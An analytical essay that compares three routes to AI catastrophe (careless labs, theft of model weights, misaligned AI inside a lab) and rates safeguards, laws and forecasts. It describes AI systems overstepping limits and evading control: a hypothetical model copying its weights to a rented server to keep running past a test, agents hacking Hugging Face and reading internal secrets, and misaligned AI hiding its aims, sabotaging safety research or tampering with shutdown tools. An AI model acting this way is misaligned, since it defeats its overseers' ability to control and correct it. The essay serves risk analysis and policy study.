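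In *AI 2027*, DeepCent now suspects that its own model is misaligned. It cannot slow down without falling behind, so it chooses a quick alignment method that everyone involved finds convincing, but the method fails. The theft has thus helped create a developer that is careless under pressure and has a misaligned AI inside it. OpenBrain's caution protects its own later models but does not fix DeepCent's.

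The two countries do nothing at first, although the race is now about level, which ought to favour a deal. China wants both sides to slow down, and the two governments discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. But neither wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced it could verify the other's compliance. The United States also expects to pull ahead again, because OpenBrain has five times as much computing power now that the government has closed rival American projects and sold it most of their chips. The two countries reach a treaty about half a year later, after negotiations between their AIs in which China's AI betrays its government.

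Lifland says in the AXRP interview that he and his co-authors tried to write a good ending with a longer pause, in case two or three months were too short to solve alignment, but struggled to find one that seemed realistic. Their difficulty is a reason to doubt that a closer race would lead to talks in time, though it mainly reflects what a few forecasters found believable.

The same caution applies to the whole story. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but a story this detailed is bound to get many things wrong. Lifland recalls giving Agent-4's particular aims a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also says the story does not simply follow the likeliest event at each point, because that would have left out surprises that are each improbable, though some are likely to occur sooner or later.

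At least one early step in the story has not happened on schedule. China was to bring its AI companies into a national project from mid-2026, but in August the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario from the group, China again steals Agent-2 while more than six months behind. Because both scenarios come from the same group, the second adds little independent support for the first.

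### One event, several routes

Suppose a lab tests the hacking skills of its model, Alder, on a machine that also holds a copy of Alder's weights. Someone has misconfigured the machine, leaving it connected to the internet. Alder copies its weights to a rented server so that it can keep working after the test's time limit. A week later, criminals break into the server and steal the copy.

The lab was careless, the model exceeded its task, and outsiders stole the weights. If the lab had sealed the test, if Alder had stopped when its time ran out, or if the rented server had been secure, the criminals would have got nothing. Calling any one of these failures the real cause would be arbitrary.

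Small changes in the facts would change the conclusion. If the engineers knew of the break-ins of 2026 and did not check the connection, the lab was plainly incautious. If they had sealed the machine well and Alder had found a flaw that nobody knew about, the misaligned model would be the better explanation. But if the lab had told Alder to finish the task by any means, it might only have done as asked.

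Investigators may also change their minds about what a model was doing, as Anthropic did about Claude's break-ins. That change would have altered a count of incidents by route.

A list of the barriers that failed is more useful for preventing the next incident than a single label. An investigator who files Alder's case under theft may recommend better protection for rented servers but leave the test machine connected to the internet.

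## Which safeguards work against which route?

No single safeguard blocks all three routes. Perfect security would keep thieves from taking Alder's weights, but the lab's managers could still cut Alder's tests short. Even if Alder had no unintended aims and was safe to use inside the lab, a thief could retrain it as a weapon.

The table rates seven measures against each of the three routes. A measure "blocks" a route if it can stop the harm when it works as intended, "delays" a route if it makes the harm slower, smaller or easier to catch, and "leaves open" a route if it has little effect on it.

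| Measure | Incautious lab | Weight theft | Misaligned AI inside a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Leaves open: the managers hold the keys | Blocks weaker attackers, delays the strongest states | Delays an escape, leaves sabotage open |
| Alignment training and testing | Leaves open: the lab can skip it or ignore the results | Leaves open: the thief can retrain the model | Blocks, if it works and the lab can confirm that |
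| Monitoring of internal AI | Leaves open: the lab can ignore the alerts | Leaves open: the monitors stay behind with the lab | Delays, or blocks if staff act in time |
| Outside evaluators in the lab | Delays: they expose shortcuts but cannot forbid them | Leaves open, unless they also check how the lab protects its weights | Delays: they find gaps in tests and monitoring |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Delays: governments can react | Delays the harm, because possible victims can prepare | Delays: others can step in if the lab does not |
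| Limits on computing power | Delays large training runs | Delays large-scale use, leaves small-scale use open | Delays large rogue deployments, leaves sabotage open |
| Agreements to slow down | Blocks haste caused by the race, while they hold | Leaves open: the thief need not have signed | Delays: the lab has more time for testing |

### Protecting the weights and fixing the model

Weight security can block a theft if the lab's security level on RAND's scale matches the attacker's capabilities. It may only delay a state that makes the theft a top priority. The same barriers hinder an AI that tries to copy itself out of the lab, because a cap on outgoing data slows every transfer. But a misaligned AI could falsify a safety experiment or corrupt its successor's training data without sending anything outside the lab.

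Security does not protect against a lab's own recklessness. A lab could keep Alder in a highly secure data centre and still put it in charge of a training run after only a week of tests, or its managers could decide to publish the weights.

Alignment training could eliminate the danger of a misaligned AI, because an AI that pursued only the aims its developers intended would have no reason to sabotage their work, however much access it had. But alignment tests are not yet reliable enough for labs to confirm that they have built such an AI.

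Good alignment also reliably protects only the lab's own copy. A thief who wants a weapon can cheaply train the refusals away. If the thief runs the model unchanged, good alignment makes an accidental loss of control less likely, but the thief can still use an obedient model to do harm. Labs can share alignment research, though. A hurried rival might adopt a published method if it was cheap and quick, whereas a lab's security protects only its own weights.

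### Monitoring, outside checks and disclosure

Monitoring gives people a chance to stop a misaligned AI before it does serious harm. Clymer and colleagues want labs to be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. They also want a response plan that shuts agents down if necessary and restricts their access when something looks suspicious. These tools have to work even against agents that try to defeat them, unless the lab has strong evidence that its agents are trustworthy.

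An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a misbehaving test and let the run continue. Monitoring AI agents also does little against a human spy.

Outside evaluators can find weaknesses that a lab has missed or would rather overlook, but they cannot order the lab to stop. Their effect on an incautious lab therefore depends on who reads their findings and what those readers can do.

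Disclosure gives governments time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues argue that how well a society can defend itself against a dangerous ability depends on how long after the lab discloses it malicious or irresponsible people get it. If open-weight models trail the leaders by four months, a lab that reports a new ability within a week leaves nearly four months to prepare, while a lab that waits three months, until the public release, leaves one. After a theft, disclosure could let software makers start looking for the flaws that the stolen model would find, though it cannot bring the weights back.

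### Limits on chips and on speed

Limits on computing power slow any activity that needs many chips. Export controls, for example, keep advanced chips from foreign developers, including any that have stolen a model. By the earlier figures, a thief with 160 accelerators could run ten copies of a trillion-parameter model, or about 500 agents. That is enough to help develop a pathogen or attack several companies, but matching a leading lab's workforce would take 9,600 accelerators.

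Companies may also evade chip controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. Members of Congress from both parties want stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought Congress might act before its new members take their seats (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

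Inside a lab, limiting the chips that agents can use without approval would keep a rogue deployment small, but it would not prevent sabotage, which may take only a few edits.

A government could also cap the size of training runs. This would slow an incautious lab but would not make it test more carefully, and a fixed cap weakens as methods improve. Up to 2023, the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a lab could, two years into a cap, achieve what would have taken eight times as much computing power when the cap was set.

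An agreement to slow down removes the main reason labs that understand the danger still hurry. In Gan's model, a common pace cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, a far larger reduction than any lab could achieve by slowing down on its own. But an agreement does not protect against theft, and it can make theft more attractive. Stolen weights normally lose value as newer models overtake them. If the leading labs all paused, a stolen copy would stay near the frontier for as long as the pause lasted, and a thief who had not signed could use it to pull ahead.

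Without an agreement or a law, a careful lab's measures do not bind its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that five labs each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If one lab made itself perfectly safe, the chance would fall only to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If all five labs each halved their risk, it would fall to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A modest rule that binds every lab can therefore lower the chance more than making one lab perfectly safe.

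### What current rules cover

The main rules that apply to leading labs, or soon will, require them to plan, report and submit to checks. None sets a common limit on how fast labs may develop AI.

| Rule | Internal deployment | Weight security | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through the lab's own plan and regular summaries to the state | Yes, through the lab's own plan | No limit |
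| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | No limit |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The yearly audit reaches it as far as the duties it checks do | As for internal deployment | No limit |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Unclear in the Act, explicit in the code | Yes, in the code, including theft by insiders and by models | No common limit |
| White House accord | Partly, through controls during training and deployment | Not among its four commitments | No limit |

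California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades their oversight, and how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

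The quality of the plan is largely up to the company. Delaney and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for it. A lab that promised only a week of tests before internal use might comply just by running them.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules don't cover every theft of model weights. A lab has to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But weight theft and loss of control count as such incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied Alder's weights and used them quietly, the lab could discover the theft and have no duty under these rules to report it.

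The law also counts it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it is exempt. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and began in a hacking test, so it is debatable whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. Before passing the bill, California's legislators restricted some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties.

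New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026).

Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The audit should make it harder for a lab to publish one plan and follow another. However, a compliance audit does little about a weak plan that the lab follows faithfully, and a lab can build, use and replace several models between two audits.

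The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from developing and using them, without specifying whether this includes internal use. Delaney and colleagues point out that the Act's code of practice does cover a company's own use of a model, and treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. Companies that sign the code must guard against insiders, including models that copy themselves to outside computers or commit sabotage. They must also tell the European AI Office how they use each model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but can show this in another way.

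The newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

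The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should cover at least some internal use. The companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", clearly in response to the summer's incidents. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes wording that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". No Chinese or European lab signed.

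Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when Keith reported on a debate about whether it should override state laws (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The original version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors announced a rewrite on 19 November that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

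The FRONTIER Act also comes closest to giving the government control over the pace of AI development. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency authority in grave circumstances, and a separate AI Kill Switch Act would give similar authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security. These powers could stop a dangerous system, but they would not slow the ordinary race to develop AI if the government used them only in emergencies.

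### What labs might disclose

California and New York leave labs wide discretion over what to report about internal use, and several groups proposed more exact requirements in 2026. Delaney and colleagues designed a single report format to satisfy California, New York and the EU. A lab would write a new report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that doing so was safe. The report would cover both misbehaving AI and malicious employees, but the part on employees would go to regulators in confidence, because publishing the defences could help an insider get past them.

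In their paper on disclosure, Charnock and colleagues list what outsiders most need to know. A lab would report the kinds of task it gives its internal models, how long they work without human steering, and how many people have access to them. It would also give the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. They concede that disclosing some of this could do harm. If a lab revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel compelled to follow. Details of its safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model evade them. They therefore propose that labs publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

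Pistillo and colleagues want labs to measure their human oversight instead of just describing it. A lab would plant flaws in its agents' work and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the staff. It would also list the decisions that only people may make, and test whether managers reject flawed proposals. American airports test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays.

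The results would probably overstate ordinary performance, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research also tests labs' monitors as an outside party, so it might gain work from such a rule. Even so, the results would be far more informative than another description of the review process.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface before release, so they have learned little about whether a lab's own monitors work or what its AI agents can reach. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the lab, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's.

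Charnock and colleagues count two such cases so far. The first was METR's test of Anthropic's monitors in March 2026, which took one researcher three weeks. METR called one of the weaknesses it found "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems, so an outside tester would probably have missed it. The second was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. It was planned for two days but took six, partly because the evaluators needed to address limits in their first drafts.

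The main recommendation is that evaluators stay at the lab continuously, because a team that leaves after three weeks cannot see what the lab changes afterwards. Nuclear power offers a precedent, as the American regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The evaluators would examine at least the lab's monitoring, the restrictions on its agents and the alignment of its models, and publish a detailed report every quarter. The lab could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings. Serious concerns that the lab failed to resolve would go to its board or another oversight body and, in time, to a government agency.

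The paper is frank about the difficulties:

- **Secrets.** Evaluators will overhear things outside their remit and could take them to a competitor. A waiting period before they may join one would help. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.
- **Legal risk.** A court could force evaluators to hand over what they found. A federal court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a security breach. In a voluntary scheme, the labs that take part bear this risk and the others avoid it.
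- **Capacity.** Few organisations can do this work, and they would have to take staff away from other tests and research.
- **Independence.** Evaluators who share an office with a lab's staff for years may grow too sympathetic, and the staff may keep sensitive discussions out of their hearing.

Labs may also want an exit clause that would let them withdraw before the findings are published. The paper mentions this as a possible way to ease their worries, but it would make the exercise much less useful, because readers would see mostly the favourable reports.

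Redactions can do similar damage. Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far, and that a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped midway. They doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

Embedded assessments would at first do little against weight theft, because the proposal focuses on internal AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could later examine how labs protect their weights and whether they keep any promises to slow down. Checking those promises could make an agreement between labs much easier to trust.

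### The case against tighter security

Security and outside scrutiny can conflict. A model is harder to steal when fewer people can reach it, and some of RAND's experts would limit access to a few dozen people at most. But those few would control a system that might do the work of thousands, and hardly any colleagues would be able to object. A lab could also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, although the company must justify them and keep the full text for five years.

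Embedded assessments partly answer this worry. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who work under supervision on the lab's own devices are a smaller security risk than evaluators who connect remotely, because nobody has to send credentials over the internet. A lab can keep secrets from thieves and still give inspectors access. But the inspectors need some independence from the lab, because its secrecy leaves few other people who could contradict its account.

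Some critics argue, more radically, that better security could speed up the AI race. They reason that if anyone could steal a model as soon as a lab had trained it, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so few companies or states would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever built the most powerful AI first could keep it and might dominate everyone else, so every company and state would have a strong reason to hurry. The real world is between these extremes, and on this view every improvement in security moves it towards the second.

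Gan's model of the race gives this some support, because most of the difference in risk between racing and a common pace comes from the contest for the commercial prize. Security makes that prize more valuable by making it easier to keep. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion, because a leader that is further ahead takes more care, and security preserves its lead. Which effect is stronger depends on whether labs hurry mainly to win the prize or because a rival is close behind.

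The argument also fits the evidence poorly, because it implies that labs would invest little while states can steal their models, yet investors have put a lot of money into labs that cannot yet keep out a determined state. One proponent admits to being puzzled by this. The reason is probably that a lab can sell access to its model for months even if a spy has a copy, and that the spy still needs chips. If so, somewhat better security would not much change the incentive to race.

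The argument also leaves out misuse, as the same proponent acknowledges. A terrorist group with a stolen model could cause a pandemic whether or not the theft discouraged investors. Clymer and colleagues see some benefits in wider access, but they favour caution from the point when models can rapidly improve to catastrophic abilities until society has shown that it can withstand attacks.

Weak security would also be a poor way to slow the race, because it would do so by giving more people access to dangerous models. It would undermine an agreement to slow down, since a lab that pauses needs to know that nobody will steal the model it is holding back. The critics have a stronger argument about power. If a lab can keep a very capable model to itself, it matters more who inside the lab controls the model and whether anyone outside can check what they do with it.

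## Which route is the most dangerous?

None of the three routes is the most dangerous in every respect. A misaligned AI inside a lab can have the best model and the most chips, while a stolen model is the hardest to switch off. An incautious lab is dangerous in a simpler way, because it leaves out safeguards that someone would otherwise have to defeat.

### The routes side by side

| | Incautious lab | Weight theft | Misaligned AI inside a lab |
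|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The lab's managers, then customers, strangers or the model itself | A spy, hacker or insider, then whoever runs the copy | The AI, often through work that staff have given it |
| How close is the model to the most capable one? | Level with it at a leading lab, about four months behind for the best open-weight models | Level with it at first if the thief takes the newest model, then further behind unless it speeds up research | It may be the most capable one, because labs use new models before they release them |
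| How much computing power does it have? | A great deal at a leading lab, little for most people who download a published model | From a few servers for criminals to whole data centres for a state | The lab's own, but an unauthorised operation must stay small to stay hidden |
| What warning would there be? | Often some, since staff know which tests the lab skipped, though outsiders may not hear of it | Perhaps none, because copying leaves the original in place | Perhaps minor misbehaviour, but little from an AI that hides its aims |
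| Can anyone switch it off? | Yes on the lab's own computers, no once the weights are public | Not the lab, and others only by reaching the thief's chips | Yes, if staff notice while it still runs only in the lab |
| Who could stop it? | Managers, the board or the lab's government | The lab's security staff before the theft, mainly foreign governments after it | The lab's staff, with help from monitors and outside evaluators |

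The misaligned AI looks most dangerous in the rows on capability and computing power. But an AI that has to stay hidden can benefit fully from the lab's resources only if it can pursue its aims through its assigned work, for example by sabotaging safety research.

A warning is useful only if somebody recognises it in time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack until after somebody notified the FBI. OpenAI owned the computers, had launched the agents and had received earlier alerts. A lab whose weights a spy had copied would have much less evidence that something was wrong.

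OpenAI could at least stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that they never copied themselves out of the company and that their weights kept running on OpenAI's machines. But a lab can't assume it will always be able to shut its AI down. Axios reports that the same agents broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, a term that usually covers passwords and keys. An AI with such access might also be able to tamper with its shutdown tools.

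The people causing the harm at an incautious lab are also the ones best placed to stop it. Their government can overrule them, but it has little power over a stolen copy of a model in another country's data centre.

### How the risks add up

Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and that the three are independent. People avoid catastrophe only if they avoid it on all three routes, so the chance of at least one is

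1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Removing one route leaves a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of catastrophe. The risk falls by 8.1 percentage points instead of 10 because in some cases another route would have led to catastrophe anyway.

The routes are unlikely to be independent. A fierce race between labs, for example, encourages them to skimp on testing, security and monitoring. To model such a common cause, suppose we are equally likely to live in a careful world, where each route has a 2% risk, or a careless one, where each has an 18% risk.

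| | Risk on each route | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Careful world | 2% | 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9% |
| Careless world | 18% | 1 − 0.82³ ≈ 44.9% |
| Average of the two | 10% | About 25.4% |

Each route still has an average risk of 10%. The total risk is slightly lower than before because the catastrophes overlap more, since the carelessness that allows one often allows another.

Removing one route now lowers the total from about 25% to about 18%. Making every world the careful kind lowers it to about 6%, even with all three routes still open. Someone who ranked the routes one at a time would find them tied and miss the change that helps most. But nobody knows how much of the real risk has a common cause, and ending a race may be far harder than securing a data centre.

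With a common cause, a failure on one route also tells us something about the others. Treat the percentages as chances of a serious but survivable failure, and suppose that a theft occurs. The chance that we live in the careless world rises from 50% to

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 90%.

The risk on each of the other routes then rises from 10% to 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 2% = 16.4%, even if the theft does not contribute to those failures. After a theft, it would therefore make sense for a lab to check its tests and monitors as well as its security.

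The largest risk is also not always the best one to work on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% from a misaligned AI, 10% from an incautious lab and 5% from theft. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27.3%. If a given budget could either cut the misalignment risk by a tenth or halve the theft risk, spending it on misalignment would lower the overall chance to about 26.0%, and spending it on theft would lower it to about 25.4%.

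Some experts think theft is the easier problem. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said that protecting weights does not require solving any new fundamental scientific problem, whereas he thought alignment would require researchers to go into new territory.

### What forecasters have said

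The clearest published estimates concern theft. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, reports two polls of people at AI security events. People have also made forecasts about theft on the forecasting sites Manifold, where they bet play money, and Metaculus, where they enter probabilities.

| What the question asked | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
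| Whether a state will "most likely" steal a US company's most advanced weights before 2030 | 27 people at a workshop in Berkeley | November 2024 | 21 agreed, 4 were neutral, 2 disagreed |
| Whether the US government would find out within a month if a state stole such weights in 2027 | A group of 10 at an online session | January 2025 | 46.9% chance |
| Whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that it believes a cyberattack took its weights | Traders on Manifold | May 2026 | 41% chance |
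| Whether somebody will confirm before 2027 that the agents in the Hugging Face attack took OpenAI weights | 14 forecasters on Metaculus | September 2026 | 7% chance |

In the workshop, 78% of those who answered agreed with the statement, which is good evidence that this group thought theft likely. The result gives no precise probability of theft, because a person who put the chance at 55% and one who put it at 95% could both have agreed. People who attend a security workshop may also worry about theft more than other experts do.

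The Manifold price is weak evidence because few people traded. A single bet of 78 units of play money moved it from 43.3% to 39.6%. A lab must also discover and announce a theft for the question to resolve "yes", so a theft that stayed hidden would count as a "no". A much broader question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asked whether anyone would steal or leak the weights of any AI system from a leading lab before 2030, so an accidental leak of a minor model could count.

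For the misaligned AI route, Dean estimates the chance that the leading American company's best model could copy itself out of its data centre. His forecast is below 1% at the end of 2026, 4% in August 2027 and 30% in December 2027. Respondents to the January poll estimated that a model would need roughly enough skill to solve half the hacking problems that take five top experts a year. Dean then lowered the chances to allow for strong security.

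Those percentages describe whether an escape would succeed, which is only one part of the risk of catastrophe. If the model had a 20% chance of trying to escape and an escape had a 10% chance of leading to extreme harm, the 30% would become

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6%.

Both added numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out an AI that does its damage without leaving the lab. Dean's own figures also assume the rapid progress of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up research a thousandfold by December 2027, so they are forecasts about that scenario as much as about the real world.

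None of these polls included a question about reckless development. A fair one would be hard to write, because somebody would have to judge what a lab knew and whether its safeguards were adequate. The 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model of the race is an assumption rather than a forecast.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such numbers can guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that a well-founded probability needs either many similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to ranking the routes by comparing Manifold's 41% with Dean's 30%. It matters less for questions that don't depend on a probability, such as whether anyone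 can switch off a stolen model.

### Misaligned AI in a leading lab first

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued for worrying more about AI takeover than about criminals with open-weight models. The reasoning is that governments resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly once a smaller one has happened, so early action is most valuable against a danger that gives no such warning.

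Misuse would probably give some warning before it caused a catastrophe. On Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by groups other than states, the median number of deaths is zero, and AI would presumably double attackers' effectiveness before multiplying it by a thousand. A small AI-assisted attack would therefore come first and prompt a crackdown in time to prevent a catastrophic one. A misaligned superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure to win, and by then it would be too late to make up years of missing alignment research.

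This argument treats the two dangers differently, which needs defending. If AI improves gradually, we should expect weaker models to try clumsily to take over before a stronger one succeeds, just as we should expect terrorists with weak AI help to attack before those with strong help. The usual answer is that a weak AI has a reason to wait, whereas a terrorist with poor tools may attack anyway. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait, and their attack is the kind of early shock that might lead governments to act.

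Astral Codex Ten's argument that misuse would give a warning is also uncertain. The author concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the first small improvement and the thousandfold one. In that case, there could be as little warning of a pathogen as of a hidden AI.

### Theft by states first

The Cipher Brief calls the theft of unreleased internal models "the real risk to U.S. national interests". A state that steals one of the world's most capable models can remove its safeguards and already has chips to run it on. Thiergart likewise considers losing the safety training and control over who uses the model much more harmful than losing the intellectual property. This position also assumes very little about AI, since it requires only that states keep spying on each other, not that a model has hidden aims.

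However, China could threaten American interests by using a stolen model to improve its weapons or its economy, without causing mass death or permanent loss of human control. It would have good reasons to keep the model away from terrorists and to avoid losing control of it, so a theft by a careful state might be much less dangerous than one by criminals. The harm becomes extreme if the state uses the model in a major attack, fails to control it, or lets others steal it.

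Thieves may also gain less from stealing model weights than they once did. The Cipher Brief cited estimates that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, now trail by about four months, while Astral Codex Ten estimates six. The argument for ranking theft as the most dangerous route is therefore strongest for internal models that can speed up AI research, because a thief could not download a substitute.

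### Careless and open developers first

A careless developer leaves no safeguards to defeat, and careful labs cannot make up for that by being even more careful. The risk therefore depends more on the least careful developer than on the average one.

Those who consider this route less dangerous cite the leading labs' head start in capability and computing power. Astral Codex Ten expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers if those labs have controlled their own models.

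The reply applies only to developers who are behind. A leading lab that cuts its tests short has the most capable model and abundant chips, and there is no stronger defender to rely on. It is also likely to have misaligned AI inside it without knowing, so in that case the argument for ranking careless developers first is largely the same as the argument for ranking misaligned AI first. The two sides disagree more sharply about open-weight models from developers further behind, mainly over how much a few months' warning helps.

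### Those who doubt all three

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through important jobs and people to remain in control of it. They reject the idea that each route is a path to catastrophe that governments must close at the source:

- **Carelessness.** A country that lets its companies use AI unsafely suffers most of the accidents itself, so it has reason to regulate. The essay compares this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.
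- **Stolen weights.** A theft is a shock for which society should prepare. Email filters stop fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and controls on dangerous biological materials work whatever advice a terrorist has received.
- **Misaligned AI.** An organisation tests a system in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

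They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare the risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They accept that models deceive people, but regard deception as an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it.

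*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take decades to approve an AI system, but many doctors already consult chatbots on their own. When an update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", its owners took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on using it. That is hard to reconcile with the story of the paperclip robot, in which a misbehaving AI is promptly shut down. The labs are among the boldest users, and they can use a new model in their own research without anyone's approval.

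The doubters' argument looks weakest when applied to labs' internal use of AI. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after unwelcome test results, as the doubters would predict. But labs have given thousands of agents access to their research systems even though standard alignment tests cannot reliably identify a misaligned model. A country's interest in avoiding accidents also restrains its development of AI less than its use of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly limit their claim about arms races to use.

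Calling a risk speculative does not settle how to act before the research is finished. If the true risk were equally likely to be zero or 20%, a government that had to decide today would face a 10% risk. The possibility that the risk was zero would be a reason to fund research quickly, but a poor reason to delay action. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can justify the equal odds or the 20%, which is why they prefer measures that would help whatever the true risk is.

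*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, takes misuse more seriously than slow diffusion alone would suggest. It accepts that attackers do not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids could be at real risk. But it argues that restricting powerful models would gain only a few months, so it wants governments to spend on better software security and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. This plan depends on governments acting, and the paper admits that the American government has so far done little.

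Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035. Its main concern is biosecurity, and slow adoption of AI in offices does nothing to reduce that risk.

The disagreement affects policy because some remedies conflict. Wide access to powerful models helps defenders and keeps a few companies from becoming too strong, but it would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting wide access cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

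### Dangers outside the three routes

Suppose Alder has no unintended aims, its lab has tested it for months and nobody has stolen it. The lab's chief executive could still order it to break into government networks, manipulate officials and help a small group take power. Alder would be doing what its operator wanted, so better alignment would make it more reliable at carrying out these orders. Strong weight security would not prevent this either, and might leave fewer colleagues able to notice it.

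An engineer could attempt something similar without the managers' knowledge by training Alder to obey only that engineer. To the rest of the lab, Alder would then be a misaligned AI, though its aims would have come from a person. Monitoring might catch this, but a search only for flaws that arise by accident in training could miss it.

Ordinary customers can also misuse a model without stealing it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses AI to gather personal details, choose a victim and write a persuasive email. Each request looks harmless, and only the criminal's software connects them. Even a careful lab may miss the pattern, so it would be unfair to blame every such case on incaution.

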